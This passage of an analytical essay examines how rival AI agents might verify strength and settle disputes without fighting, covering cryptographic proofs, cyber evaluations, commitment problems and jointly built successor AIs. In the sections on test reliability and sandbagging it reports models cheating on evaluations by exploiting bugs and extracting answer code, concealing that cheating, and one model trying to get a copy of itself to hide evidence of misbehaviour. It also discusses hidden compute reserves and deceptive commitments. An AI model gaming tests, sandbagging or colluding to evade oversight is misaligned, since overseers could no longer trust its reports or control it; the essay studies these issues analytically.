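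A's exact chance of winning is 73 per cent. If each side would lose 10 by fighting, a fight is worth 63 to A and 17 to B, so both prefer the settlement. From the result, A can work out only that B scored between 55 and 75. The rounding never makes fighting more attractive than the settlement, because it moves the division by at most 10, no more than either side would lose by fighting. If fights were less destructive, the agents would have to round more finely, and each would learn more about the other.

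Most of the calculation is checking the hashes, which takes tens of thousands of gates and well under a second on an ordinary computer. This basic version relies on A to build the circuit honestly, but more elaborate versions catch a dishonest circuit. B also learns the result first and could stop without passing it on. No protocol between two parties can completely prevent one from stopping early, so the agreement in step 2 should penalise an agent that does. The agents could also use the same method to run a lottery, in which both supply random numbers and the circuit reveals only the winner.

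### Is the tested system the one that would fight?

The division is correct only for the scores that go into it. The hash check prevents A from entering 95 instead of 85, but A might have borrowed a stronger model on the day of the test. Even an honest agent might test one version and fight with another. Sable, for instance, proves the output of a whole-number version of the model, which picks the same next token as the original only 86 per cent of the time. (Whether a high score means an agent would win a fight is a separate problem.)

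Nuclear disarmament is the closest worked example. Inspectors want to confirm that an object a country offers for dismantling is a real warhead, but the country won't reveal its design. In 2014, Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a physical version of a zero-knowledge proof in *Nature*. Their test compares the object with a template, a warhead that both sides accept as genuine.

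A beam of neutrons passes through the object, and detectors behind it count how many get through at each point. The raw counts would form a picture of the design, so the country secretly preloads each detector with the counts that a genuine warhead would block. Suppose a detector would register 1,000 neutrons with nothing in front of it, and a genuine warhead lets 300 through at that point. The country preloads 700. A genuine warhead brings the total to 1,000, and the same happens at every other detector, so the inspectors see a blank picture. If a fake lets 450 through, the total is 1,150.

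The country could try to preload the detectors so that a fake passes. To prevent this, it has to supply two sets, and the inspectors choose at random which set goes behind the template and which behind the object. If the country prepares one set for the template and one for the fake, it has a one in two chance of escaping detection in each round, and less than a one in a thousand chance of escaping in all of ten rounds. A team that included Glaser and Goldston later demonstrated the method on arrangements of metal cubes.

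The test shows that two objects match, which would be much easier with AI models because identical copies have identical hashes. It is harder to show that the template is genuine. With warheads, one option is to let inspectors pick the template from a deployed missile, since a country is unlikely to arm its missiles with fakes. A rival could likewise pick machines at random from those an agent is using for important work, and have protected hardware certify the hash of the model running on each. An agent that had borrowed a model for the test would then have to keep running it on all of those machines.

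None of these methods can prove that an agent has no hidden reserve. A proof that one model scored 62 does not rule out a better model on a disconnected machine, or another data centre full of copies. A demonstration therefore sets a minimum for an agent's strength. If B has a hidden model that would raise its score from 62 to 80, A's real chance of winning is 55 per cent, and fighting is worth 35 to B, which is more than the 30 it gets from the settlement. B would have done better to prove its full strength and take an even split, unless it was counting on surprise. To rule out a hidden reserve, A would need something like an inventory of B's chips and electricity use, which would carry the dangers of inspection that Coe and Vaynman describe.

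Certificates from protected hardware are only as trustworthy as the company that makes the chip. If one agent has influence over that company, the company could sign a certificate for a test that never took place. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating a test on chips from several makers, but they note that a single compromised chip could then leak the secrets. Suppose that each of two makers independently has a 5 per cent chance of being compromised. Using both makers instead of one lowers the chance of a false result from 5 per cent to 0.25 per cent, because both would have to be compromised, but it raises the chance of a leak from 5 per cent to almost 10 per cent, because one is enough.

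The warhead test avoids this problem by using detectors with no electronics, in which neutrons leave visible bubbles in a gel. Zero-knowledge proofs avoid it too, since an agent can produce them on its own machines and its rival only needs to check the mathematics. Two agents that distrust each other's chip makers might prefer a proof for the parts of a test that it can cover, even if producing it takes 50 times as much computation as running the model.

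## How well does a test predict who would win a real conflict?

Even a proof that nobody can fake shows only what happened in a test. To base a settlement on it, two agents have to infer each side's ability from its score, then use those abilities to estimate each side's probability of winning a real conflict. If they want the settlement to last, they also have to judge whether those probabilities will change.

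Small test errors are as harmless as the rounding in the previous section, as long as they shift the division by no more than either side would lose by fighting. In the running example, a strong agent would accept 72 instead of 80, because it expects only 70 from fighting. It would rather fight if a test underrated it so badly that it was offered only 60.

### What a pass proves and a failure doesn't

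Passing a test sets a lower bound on an agent's ability, but failing one doesn't set an upper bound. An agent that fails to break into a test network may lack the skill, but it may also have run out of time, had the wrong tools or got stuck on a step that has little to do with that skill.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has an example of each. The Last Ones, its simulated attack on a company network, has 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. The model never finished Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial control systems. But it got stuck on the ordinary office computers in that network, so its failure is weak evidence of how well it could attack industrial equipment.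 A later version of the same model finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. AISI limited each attempt to 100 million tokens and thinks a higher limit would probably raise the scores again.

The result of ten attempts also depends heavily on luck. A model that succeeds in 3 out of 10 could plausibly have a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. Estimating the rate to within 10 percentage points either way can take about 100 attempts.

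AISI has since built a harder simulation, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that the two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra.

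The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as saying that these results should be read as "a floor, not a ceiling". But the floor applies only to the conditions of the test, which Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists. The network had automated protection software, but no person or AI system responded to the attack. AISI had turned off one of the standard Windows defences for technical reasons, and a misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. The results therefore set a lower bound on how well the models attack a network that has these weaknesses and that nobody is watching. They don't set one for a conflict between two agents, because the rival would be watching for attacks.

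The security company Irregular had tested GPT-6 Astra in September. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) found that the model could exploit serious flaws in a range of systems but did not succeed against fully hardened ones. The two findings are compatible because the targets and conditions differed. But a rival that took the September result as the limit of the model's ability might have felt safe behind a network like Zero Energy.

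### The same model with two scores

Scores also depend on the harness, the software that passes information to a model and manages its memory. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules a model has to work out by playing. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with a standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model saves. It scored 99.9 per cent with a harness that also preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", it scored 96.7 per cent with the second harness, far more than at maximum effort with the first.

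Older models show the same effect. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how similar changes raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, although the two scores came from different harnesses.

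A common harness is useful for comparing models, but agents in a real conflict would use their own setups. A test meant to settle a dispute should therefore let each agent choose its setup, as long as the agent could use that setup in a conflict.

They would also need to agree on what counts as success. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for the tasks that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated three time horizons:

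| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range that METR considers reliable |

METR does not regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. The choice of figure also affects the model's ranking. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the lowest figure puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Mythos Preview, while the highest is more than 20 times the lowest.

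METR normally counts cheating as failure, which makes sense for judging whether a model can do a job as instructed. A conflict has no rule against exploiting bugs, so cheating should arguably count as success when the test is meant to predict who would win one. But a rival's defences won't necessarily have the same flaws as METR's test software. A model that finds the answer key has shown some skill at finding weaknesses, without showing that it could do the original task.

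More than one tester has found models cheating. AISI found that every model it checked for cheating in its cyber tests tried to cheat, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6 per cent of 475 runs and Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1 per cent. Most of the models did not acknowledge it afterwards, so testers cannot rely on a model's own account of how it got its score.

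### Low scores on purpose

An agent can also sandbag, or deliberately perform below its ability. In a settlement based on strength, a low score earns a smaller share, so sandbagging makes sense only if the agent expects to gain more in some other way, such as a surprise attack. Sandbagging is a greater danger if a rival relies on old scores from safety tests, because the agent might have had a different reason to look weak in those tests, such as avoiding restrictions on its use.

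Recent evidence shows that models have some of the abilities sandbagging would require. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol was often aware of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. OpenAI also told METR about incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehavior. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught such obvious misconduct, but said it might worry more if later models showed much less of it, because they might have learned to evade detection. Similarly, catching clumsy cases of sandbagging does not rule out more skilled ones.

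OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), in a September revision, warned that a lack of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. It listed evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, among the findings to weigh against a test that found no failures. The warning was about whether the model behaves as intended, but evaluation awareness is equally a problem for measuring ability.

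Testers can repeat a test under different conditions and compare the scores. A gap shows that the lower score understates the model's ability, but it doesn't show why. GPT-6 Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores are 37 points apart, and the harness alone could explain the difference. The reason may not matter much for a settlement, because the agents can use each agent's highest demonstrated score, though they can't rule out that an agent could score higher.

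### From abilities to a win probability

Political scientists have long tried to predict the outcomes of disputes between states from measures of national power. The standard measure, the capability ratio, compares the two sides' scores on an index of military spending, military personnel, total and urban population, energy consumption, and iron and steel production. Carroll and Kenkel (2019), in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, found that this ratio is barely better than random guessing at predicting the outcomes of militarized disputes, in which states threaten or use force. They used machine learning to build a new measure from the same underlying data, and it predicted outcomes an order of magnitude better.

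Much of the trouble was therefore in the formula. That is encouraging for two agents that have exchanged test results and need to turn them into odds. But ten times better than a measure that barely beats guessing could still be a long way from the accuracy a settlement needs. (The historical record may also make prediction look harder than it is. When one state is obviously stronger, the other may give way before there is a dispute to record.)

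Forecasts of battles have not done much better. According to the Dupuy Institute's summary, the political scientist Stephen Biddle thinks none of the main approaches is empirically proven. These include the rule that an attacker needs three times the defender's strength, and Lanchester's equations, which calculate each side's losses from numbers and firepower. *Deficiency of Disparity* attributes the failures of broad measures of power to omitted factors such as doctrine, readiness and the ability to project force over a distance. Its subjects include the Russo-Japanese War, which Russia lost despite being the much larger power.

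Unlike states, which cannot rerun a war, AI agents could run copies of themselves against each other many times and count the wins. But tests such as Zero Energy measure an attack on a fixed target, so someone still has to convert the results into each agent's odds of winning a fight with the other.

The two Astra models show how much depends on that conversion. Both solved Zero Energy in every completed run, but GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours, as Help Net Security reports. Suppose each model owned a copy of the network and the first to break into the other's copy won. Judged by success rates alone, the contest would be even. If each model had a constant chance of breaking through in any given hour, the faster one would win 73 per cent of the time (42.6 divided by the sum of the two medians). If the times hardly varied from run to run, the faster one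 would almost always win. The success rates and medians are not enough to tell which of these assumptions is right.

### When strength is not a ranking

An agent's strength may not be reducible to a single number. Suppose agent A attacks quickly but noisily, B attacks slowly and quietly, and C concentrates on monitoring its own systems and blocking the attacks it notices. A usually beats B by finishing first, B usually beats C by evading the monitoring, and C usually beats A because it notices the attack. Game theorists call this kind of strength non-transitive, and rock, paper, scissors has the same pattern.

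If the favorite wins each of these contests 70 per cent of the time, no set of scores can describe them, because A's score would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's. Each agent wins half its fights when averaged over both rivals, so their overall ratings would be equal, which implies an even split between any two. But A would win 70 per cent of its fights with B, which makes fighting worth 60 to A, so A will reject an even split if it knows this.

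The agents could avoid the problem by testing each pair directly, but ten agents would need 45 tests and a hundred would need 4,950. Even then, B might learn from its test against A that noise is A's weakness. If B could switch to C's approach before a fight, its chance of beating A would rise from 30 to 70 per cent, and the test result would be out of date.

It is unclear how common such cycles would be among AI agents, but their skills do not all improve together. Irregular found GPT-6 Astra much stronger than GPT-5.6 Sol in overall cyber ability, but the two models scored almost the same on evasion (52 and 51 per cent, respectively). Against a rival that depended on detecting attacks, the upgrade might help much less than the overall result suggests.

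### Are AI agents unusually hard to measure?

Goldstein argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that AI capabilities are harder to estimate than those of a normal human adversary, which makes war between AI and humanity more likely. Two of his seven reasons largely don't apply when both sides are AI agents: humans and machines are vulnerable to different weapons (a biological weapon might do nothing to an AI system), and AI systems make decisions much faster than humans.

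The other five apply to conflicts between AI agents as well:

- There is no obvious way to convert a benchmark score into a chance of victory.
- The fighting might be over data and control of networks, and there is little record of such conflicts.
- The two sides have no earlier wars with each other to learn from.
- AI systems develop their strategies in training, and people have little insight into how they work.
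- AI systems can behave in surprising ways outside the conditions of a test.

Goldstein considers the reply that victory might be equally hard for both sides to predict, so they could still agree on the odds. The reply is strong because a settlement depends more on agreement than on accuracy. If two agents both believe the odds are 60 to 40, they can divide the prize 60 to 40 and avoid a fight, even if the true odds are 80 to 20. Goldstein answers that humans and AI systems may analyse evidence differently, that humans may be overconfident, and that greater uncertainty makes it easier for both sides to bluff. Two AI agents built in similar ways might analyse evidence more alike, and verified tests would make bluffing harder.

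AI agents might also be able to inspect each other better than humans can inspect them. Unlike an army, an agent could put a copy of itself in a sealed environment and let a copy of its rival fight it a thousand times. The results would provide the missing track record, and the rival could count them without understanding how the agent works. However, results from one simulated network might not predict what either agent would do on a different one.

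A weak agent may also be unable to design a test hard enough to measure a strong one. AISI has already had this difficulty with the Zero Energy test, which took five months to design, build and secure. A model solved it the first time AISI used it, The Jakarta Post reports. The test can no longer show which of the two Astra models is more likely to succeed, because neither has failed a completed run. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a November METR update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), reports that capabilities in software and AI research are also getting harder to measure as they improve.

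### Same evidence, different forecasts

Suppose two agents are disputing a prize worth 100. They have shared everything they know, but each uses its own model of the conflict and expects to win with probability 0.7. If each would lose 10 by fighting, whatever the outcome, each expects to gain 60 on average from a fight. Together they would need at least 120 to settle, so no division of the prize can satisfy both.

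Disclosing more cannot help these agents, because they disagree about the formula that turns strengths into odds, as Clifton warned real agents might. In the race between the two Astra models, the slower side might estimate its chances at 50 per cent from success rates, while the quicker side might estimate its own at 73 per cent from speed. They would demand 40 and 63, which total 3 more than the 100 at stake, and would fight even though both had seen the same test results.

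Two sides can disagree a little about their chances of winning and still settle peacefully. If the prize is worth 100 and the combined costs of conflict are 20, a peaceful division exists as long as the two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to no more than 120 per cent. For example, if each side expects to win 55 per cent of the time and to bear costs of 10, each demands at least 45, which leaves 10 to divide between them.

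Averaging the forecasts does not resolve a larger disagreement. If each agent puts its own chances at 70 per cent, the average gives each of them 50, but each still expects 60 from a fight. A simulated war may not resolve the disagreement either. Each agent expects 70 from a simulator it considers accurate, but it may trust only a simulator that uses its own assumptions. The agents would then disagree about how to build the simulator.

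A more promising approach is to test the forecasts. The agents could each predict the results of 100 simulated clashes under varied conditions, having agreed in advance to divide the prize according to the model that predicts best. An agent that trusts its own model expects to win this contest, so it has a reason to take part. Carroll and Kenkel similarly compared measures of power by how well they predicted disputes. Testing forecasts works only if the models make different predictions about something the simulated clashes can show. If the models differ on whether human defenders would step in during a real attack, simulations without human defenders will not settle the question.

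### How quickly a result goes out of date

In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks leading models could complete had been doubling every 4.7 months, compared with its November 2025 estimate of 8 months. AISI says two later models were well ahead of both trends.

A simple model shows how such growth might affect a settlement. Suppose two agents, A and B, start equal, and the odds of winning are proportional to the length of the tasks each can complete. If both improve at the same rate, the odds stay even. If A's task length doubles every 4.7 months and B's doesn't change, A's chance of winning reaches 60 per cent after just under three months. Beyond that point, A would rather fight than accept an even split. If B's task length doubles every 8 months, A takes almost seven months to reach 60 per cent.

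Actual progress can be much less smooth. METR published its results for GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June 2026, and OpenAI published the system card for GPT-6 Astra ten weeks later. Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, while Astra succeeded in every completed run. An agent that switched from Sol to Astra could overturn a measured balance of capability in a day. An upgrade may not even come with a new name, since AISI's results for Mythos Preview improved greatly with a later version of the same model.

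The rate of improvement is also hard to know. METR reviewed internal data at Anthropic between August and October 2026 and concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast plausible. Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR had found most useful, so a rival could not check the estimate itself.

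If a conflict is as messy as real work, test scores may exaggerate how quickly an agent's chances of winning change. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google that models are much less capable at real work than benchmarks suggest. At OpenAI, the length of real tasks that models completed 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's results would predict.

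The agents could keep their estimate current by repeating the test. A successful run of Zero Energy with GPT-6.2 Astra cost a median of $168, so 100 runs would cost about $17,000. The agents could afford that every month if the stakes were high. But if a new result showed that one side had become stronger, that side would have a reason to demand a larger share.

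## Why would both sides keep the agreement afterwards?

Two agents can learn from a verified test what a fight would probably bring, but the test doesn't stop either of them from starting one. Suppose the strong agent and the weak agent in the running example draw lots for the block of computing capacity, with an 80 per cent chance for the strong one. If the strong agent loses the draw, it has nothing, and a fight is still worth 70 to it. If the weak agent loses, it is also better off fighting, since it could expect 10. Signing a treaty before a draw or a simulated war doesn't change this if the loser can break the treaty. As Clifton notes in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, the loser has no reason to concede unless it has already bound itself to honor the result.

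*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) compares such a lottery to arbitration in a contract dispute. Both parties prefer arbitration to an expensive trial if each has about the same chance of winning either way. But arbitration has little to offer if the loser can still go to court. War avoids this problem in Powell's model because it eliminates one side.

A proportional split is more stable than a lottery. If one agent holds 80 and the other holds 20, neither gains by fighting, because a fight is worth only 70 to the first and 10 to the second. Agents that can't bind themselves to an agreement should therefore prefer a split wherever the prize can be divided. But the split is stable only while the agents' relative strength stays roughly the same.

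### War between agents that know the odds

Suppose agent A would beat agent B 80 per cent of the time today, but only 50 per cent of the time later, because B is improving faster. The prize is worth 100 now and another 300 later. A war reduces each side's payoff by 10, and the winner gets both amounts. Both agents know all of this.

1. If A attacks now, it expects 80 per cent of 400, less 10, which is 310. B expects 70.
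2. If they wait, B can fight later for half of 300, less 10, which is 140. B won't accept less than that, so A can get at most 160 of the later prize.
3. Even if B gives up the whole of the first 100, peace is worth at most 260 to A. A attacks.

The war destroys 20, so both would do better with a division of 320 to 80. But that division requires B to settle for 80 of the later 300 when it could get 140 by fighting. B may sincerely promise this today, but both agents can see that B will later have a reason to break the promise. This is purely a commitment problem, since neither side is hiding anything.

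Powell shows that, in general, such wars occur when the amount the rising side can secure by fighting increases by more than peace would save. Here the amount B can secure rises from 70 to 140, and peace saves only 20. Peace would be possible if a war cost each side at least 35, or if A's chance of winning fell no lower than two-thirds.

How suddenly the odds change also matters. Suppose the later 300 arrives in three rounds of 100, and A's chance of winning falls to 70, then 60, then 50 per cent. A peaceful deal now exists in which A takes everything in the first two rounds and 60 in each of the last two. A gets 320 in total, and neither agent would do better by fighting in any round. A's chance falls as far as before, but B never gains enough in one step to make the remaining promises worthless.

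The decline may not be so gradual for AI agents. Goldstein expects power to shift quickly in a conflict between humans and AI, partly because new abilities can emerge suddenly as developers add data and computing power, and partly because AI systems may speed up their own improvement. Between two AI agents, only the difference in their progress matters, so rapid improvement is harmless if they keep pace, but a single upgrade to one side could still change the odds suddenly.

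Powell argues that uncertainty about strength explains some wars poorly. Of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years. According to Fearon, whom Powell cites, fighters usually understand each other's capabilities and resolve well after the first few years. Britain's decision to fight in 1939 is a less clear case. Britain had become more confident that Hitler's demands were too large to satisfy, but Germany may still have doubted that Britain would stand firm.

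### Paying early or posting a bond

A needs another 50 to make keeping the peace worthwhile. If B owned something else worth 60 and handed it over at once, together with the first 100, A would get 320 and B would end up with 80. Both would do better than in a war, and A wouldn't have to trust B to do anything later. But B may have nothing else to hand over, since most of its wealth is wealth it doesn't have yet.

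Transfers can also change the balance of strength. In the running example, the agents are dividing computing capacity, which they can also use to fight. If the strong agent takes its 80 and uses the extra capacity to raise its chance of winning above 90 per cent, it would expect to gain more from a new fight for the whole block than from keeping its share, so it can demand a larger share.

Powell discusses a model in which Fearon found that concessions that shift the odds of winning a war don't necessarily lead to one. If each concession changes the odds only slightly, the side making them does no better by fighting than by conceding again. War becomes a danger when one concession changes the odds abruptly, as giving up a mountain pass might. Powell calculates that in a version where war would destroy a fifth of what is in dispute, the odds would have to shift by at least 25 percentage points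 at once to guarantee fighting. Smaller steps may keep the peace, but the weak agent could end up with far less than the 20 it agreed to.

With escrow, B deposits assets that it loses only if it breaks its promise by fighting. If B has promised to keep only 80 of the later prize, it would gain 60 by fighting, so the deposit has to be worth more than 60 to B. It doesn't have to be worth anything to A, which makes escrow possible in some cases where a transfer isn't. Deposits could also make the lottery work, but the strong agent could expect 70 from a fight after losing the draw, so its deposit would have to be worth more than 70 to it.

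Whoever holds the deposit must be able to keep it from B even after B has grown stronger, and a custodian that powerful might keep it for itself. Software might serve as custodian for digital assets, but it can't stop an agent from seizing a data centre. *trade or merge?* (Dai, 2008) describes the same difficulty for minds that can rewrite their own goals. A trusted third party could help them all adopt a common goal, but once they have combined into two large groups, nobody may be left to fill that role.

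### Caps and repeated tests

Clifton mentions that a rising power could promise to limit its growth or to compensate its rival for it. Compensation works if B pays it in advance or secures it with a deposit. A cap on growth would have to keep A's chance of winning at or above two-thirds. B would have good reason to agree, since it could still get 90 later, compared with 70 from a war now.

Goldstein proposes caps on AI capabilities to reduce the risk of war with humans, but sees no obvious compromise over an AI system's right to improve itself, because even a limited right would allow a limited shift in power. The example suggests that this is too pessimistic, because a limited shift is tolerable if fighting is destructive enough. Enforcing the cap may be harder than agreeing on it. A could count B's chips, despite the dangers of inspection that Coe and Vaynman describe, but B might become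 much stronger by finding a better way to use the chips it has.

The agents could also repeat their tests and divide each new prize according to the latest result, but this rule can cause a war that a different division would prevent. In the two-period example, it gives A 80 now and 150 later, a total of 230, so A would rather fight for 310. Even when the decline is spread over four rounds, A gets 80, 70, 60 and 50, a total of 260, and still attacks. The peaceful deal described above compensates A for giving up its early advantage by giving it more than its current strength would justify in three of the four rounds and exactly that much in the other.

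Repeated tests are more useful for checking that B has stayed below a cap, but they have to be quick. A commenter on *Self-modification as a game theory problem*, a LessWrong post about cooperation between AI systems, points out that a weaker side may drag out negotiations if it is gaining power in the meantime.

### Building a joint successor

All of these remedies leave two armed agents that have to guard against each other, and the expense of guarding can itself be a reason to fight. Powell cites a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to dictatorship. In the running example, a strong agent would rather fight if it had to spend more than 10 on guarding its 80 and victory would remove the need for guards.

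A merger would remove the need for guards without a war. In the discussion under *Self-modification as a game theory problem*, one participant describes how two AI systems might do it:

1. They bargain over the design of a joint AI.
2. They build it in a place that both can monitor.
3. They gradually transfer all their resources to it.
4. Both original systems shut down, and the new one pursues their combined goals.

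Dai compares this with a merger of two companies. Companies that trade with each other have to negotiate and enforce contracts. Merging avoids some of that expense, but the owners have to keep supervising the managers who run the combined firm. Two AI systems might only have to check their successor's goals once, while building it. Dai thinks this would be much easier than verifying what code an existing AI is running. In the two-period example, the successor could carry out the division of 320 to 80, because B would no longer exist to break its promise.

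The agents would have to specify what the successor should pursue. Dai suggests a weighted average of their utility functions, which assign a number to how much each agent values each outcome. In the values handshake that LessWrong describes, each agent's values are weighted by its chance of winning a conflict.

However, an agent's weight does not by itself determine its share of the resources. Suppose the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, and each agent values every unit of computing capacity equally. The successor scores 0.8 for each unit it uses for the strong agent's goals and 0.2 for each unit it uses for the weak agent's, so it uses every unit for the strong agent's goals. The same weights would produce an 80–20 split if each agent's score rose with the logarithm of its capacity, so that each extra unit added less to the score than the one before. The agents also have to agree on a scale for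 their scores, because an agent that multiplied all its scores by ten would gain influence without changing its weight.

They could avoid these problems by writing the division into the successor's goals. If the prize can't be divided, they could first transfer all their resources to the successor and then draw lots to decide whose goal it will serve, so that the loser has nothing left to fight with.

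Before it shuts down, each agent has to verify several things about the merger:

- The successor will pursue the agreed goals, and will still do so after it has modified itself.
- The other agent has handed over all its resources, with no hidden copy of itself or secret data centre.
- The other agent will really shut down.

Joint construction helps most with the first. The successor's design can help with the transfers. For example, the successor could serve A alone if B stops handing over its resources. The hardest part is showing that nothing has been held back, and hidden reserves cause the same problem for capability tests.

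*Proof of Collusion*, another discussion of cooperation between AI systems, describes a related trick in which an AI writes a cooperative program, presents it as its own source code, and then defects once its counterpart has cooperated. One participant suggests preventing this with protected hardware, secure start-up procedures and audits of chip factories. A jointly built successor makes the trick harder because both sides have watched its construction, but an original agent could still keep a copy of itself running elsewhere.

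A proposal in Lawfare applies similar reasoning to the United States and China. A promise to share their best AI models wouldn't be credible, because either country could secretly develop a better model and share an inferior one. The proposal is for a joint laboratory that stays at the frontier of AI, so that both countries have access to the best models. The laboratory would lose much of its value if either country secretly had a more advanced one.

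### When the demonstration helps an attacker

An agreement can also fail because of what the agents learned while making it. Suppose two equally strong agents plan to split 100 evenly, and whoever strikes first would win everything 55 per cent of the time. If fighting would destroy 10 of the attacker's resources, a surprise attack is worth 45 on average, so both prefer the 50 they get from the split.

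Now suppose that each agent has watched a copy of its rival fight in a simulation and learned where the rival is slow to respond. The first to strike would win 65 per cent of the time, which makes an attack worth 55. No division of 100 can give both agents 55, so at least one of them will want to attack. The agents already knew that they were evenly matched, but the demonstration has made peace impossible by increasing the advantage of striking first. The split would have survived if the attacker's chance of winning had risen to no more than 60 per cent.

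Powell treats a first-strike advantage as another kind of power shift. An agent that bargains instead of attacking gives its rival the chance to strike first. The peaceful deal fails for the same reason as before, but the shift happens within a single round of talks.

A test that reveals only a score would give an attacker less information to exploit. Alternatively, an agent could use the conditional disclosure that DiGiovanni and Clifton propose, demonstrating its strength only to a rival that has committed not to exploit what it learns. This protects the agent only if the rival keeps its commitment. A participant in the *Self-modification* discussion asks what happens if the hidden advantage is itself a way to cheat on commitments. Demonstrating that advantage would show the rival that the agreement is unsafe.

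### Are AI agents better than states at keeping promises?

States have few ways to bind themselves, because no higher authority can force them to keep an agreement. Clifton thinks advanced AI systems may be much better at binding themselves, since they could build a successor whose goal is to follow the treaty or let a counterpart inspect copies of them. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* argues that artificial general intelligence would make it feasible, with enough investment, to build institutions that faithfully pursue almost any specified goal until something outside them intervenes. Such an institution could enforce a treaty long after the agents that signed it had changed.

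Clifton also gives three reasons why AI systems might still fight:

- Building a more transparent successor may take so long that an agent falls behind its rivals in the meantime.
- Early systems may be able to start a destructive conflict before they can design successors or understand another system's inner workings.
- Some systems may be too complex for a rival to verify without running enormous simulations.

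The first two reasons apply to an early period of development that might pass, while the third could also apply to very advanced systems. Agents that might fight during that early period can't rely on the commitment methods of later agents.

A better ability to make binding commitments can also cause conflict. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, describes two AI systems that can each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of a resource. If neither can immediately verify what the other has done, both may lock in the demand and discover too late that their demands are incompatible.

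A simple example shows why they might take that risk. Suppose two equally strong agents would split 100 evenly if neither made a commitment, and a fight is worth 40 to each. An agent that locks in a demand for 59 gets it if the other has not committed, because the other prefers 41 to a fight. If both lock in the demand, they fight. Locking it in is the better choice unless the agent thinks there is at least a 90 per cent chance that the other has done the same. In the equilibrium where both use the same strategy, each commits 90 per cent of the time, and they fight in 81 per cent of encounters. Each averages about 42, compared with 50 if neither could commit.

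More information about strength would not help these agents, because each already knows exactly how strong the other is. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* also assumes that agents have no private information and that their commitments are fully credible, yet they can still lock in incompatible demands. An agent in this model may even choose not to learn its rival's commitment. If Bob knows that Alice can't see his demand, he has less reason to lock in a high one in the hope that she will give way. But Bob can do the same to Alice, and then neither learns of the other's commitment in time.

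The Center warns that if an agent promises to back down when demands clash, a rival that knows about the promise could exploit it by demanding more, so each agent may prefer to make its demand unconditional. Clifton suggests a series of conditional commitments, in which agents whose first demands clash move to a second bargaining process, then to a third if they clash again, and so on. The agents would have to build this into their commitments from the start, since an agent that has already locked in an unconditional demand can't agree to a second round.

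## Does dividing resources by strength reward building the means to threaten?

In the examples so far, an agent's strength was either fixed or changed for reasons unrelated to the settlement. But an agent that expects a larger share for being stronger has a reason to arm, that is, to spend resources on the ability to win or inflict harm in a conflict. If both sides arm to improve their terms, they may waste much of what they would save by avoiding conflict.

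### A contest for shares

Suppose two agents will divide a prize of 100 in proportion to what each has spent on arming. If A spends a and B spends b, A ends up with

100a/(a + b) − a

One more unit of arming raises A's share by 100b/(a + b)², and A keeps spending until that gain falls to 1, the price of the unit. B does the same. When a equals b, the condition becomes 100/(4a) = 1, so each spends 25. They still split the prize evenly, but each keeps only 25 after paying for its arms, compared with 50 if neither had armed.

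If they fight instead and the war destroys 40 per cent of the prize, the winner gets only 60, so each side spends 15 on arms. Each wins half the time and is left with 15 on average. Peaceful division therefore raises arming from 15 to 25 each, because arms then win a share of an undamaged prize. Peace saves 40 and the extra arming uses up 20 of it, so each agent is still 10 better off than with a war. A simulated war would encourage just as much arming as a peaceful division.

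Part of this result depends on what a war destroys. If a war cost each agent 10 and left the prize intact, as in the running example, each would spend 25 on arms either way.

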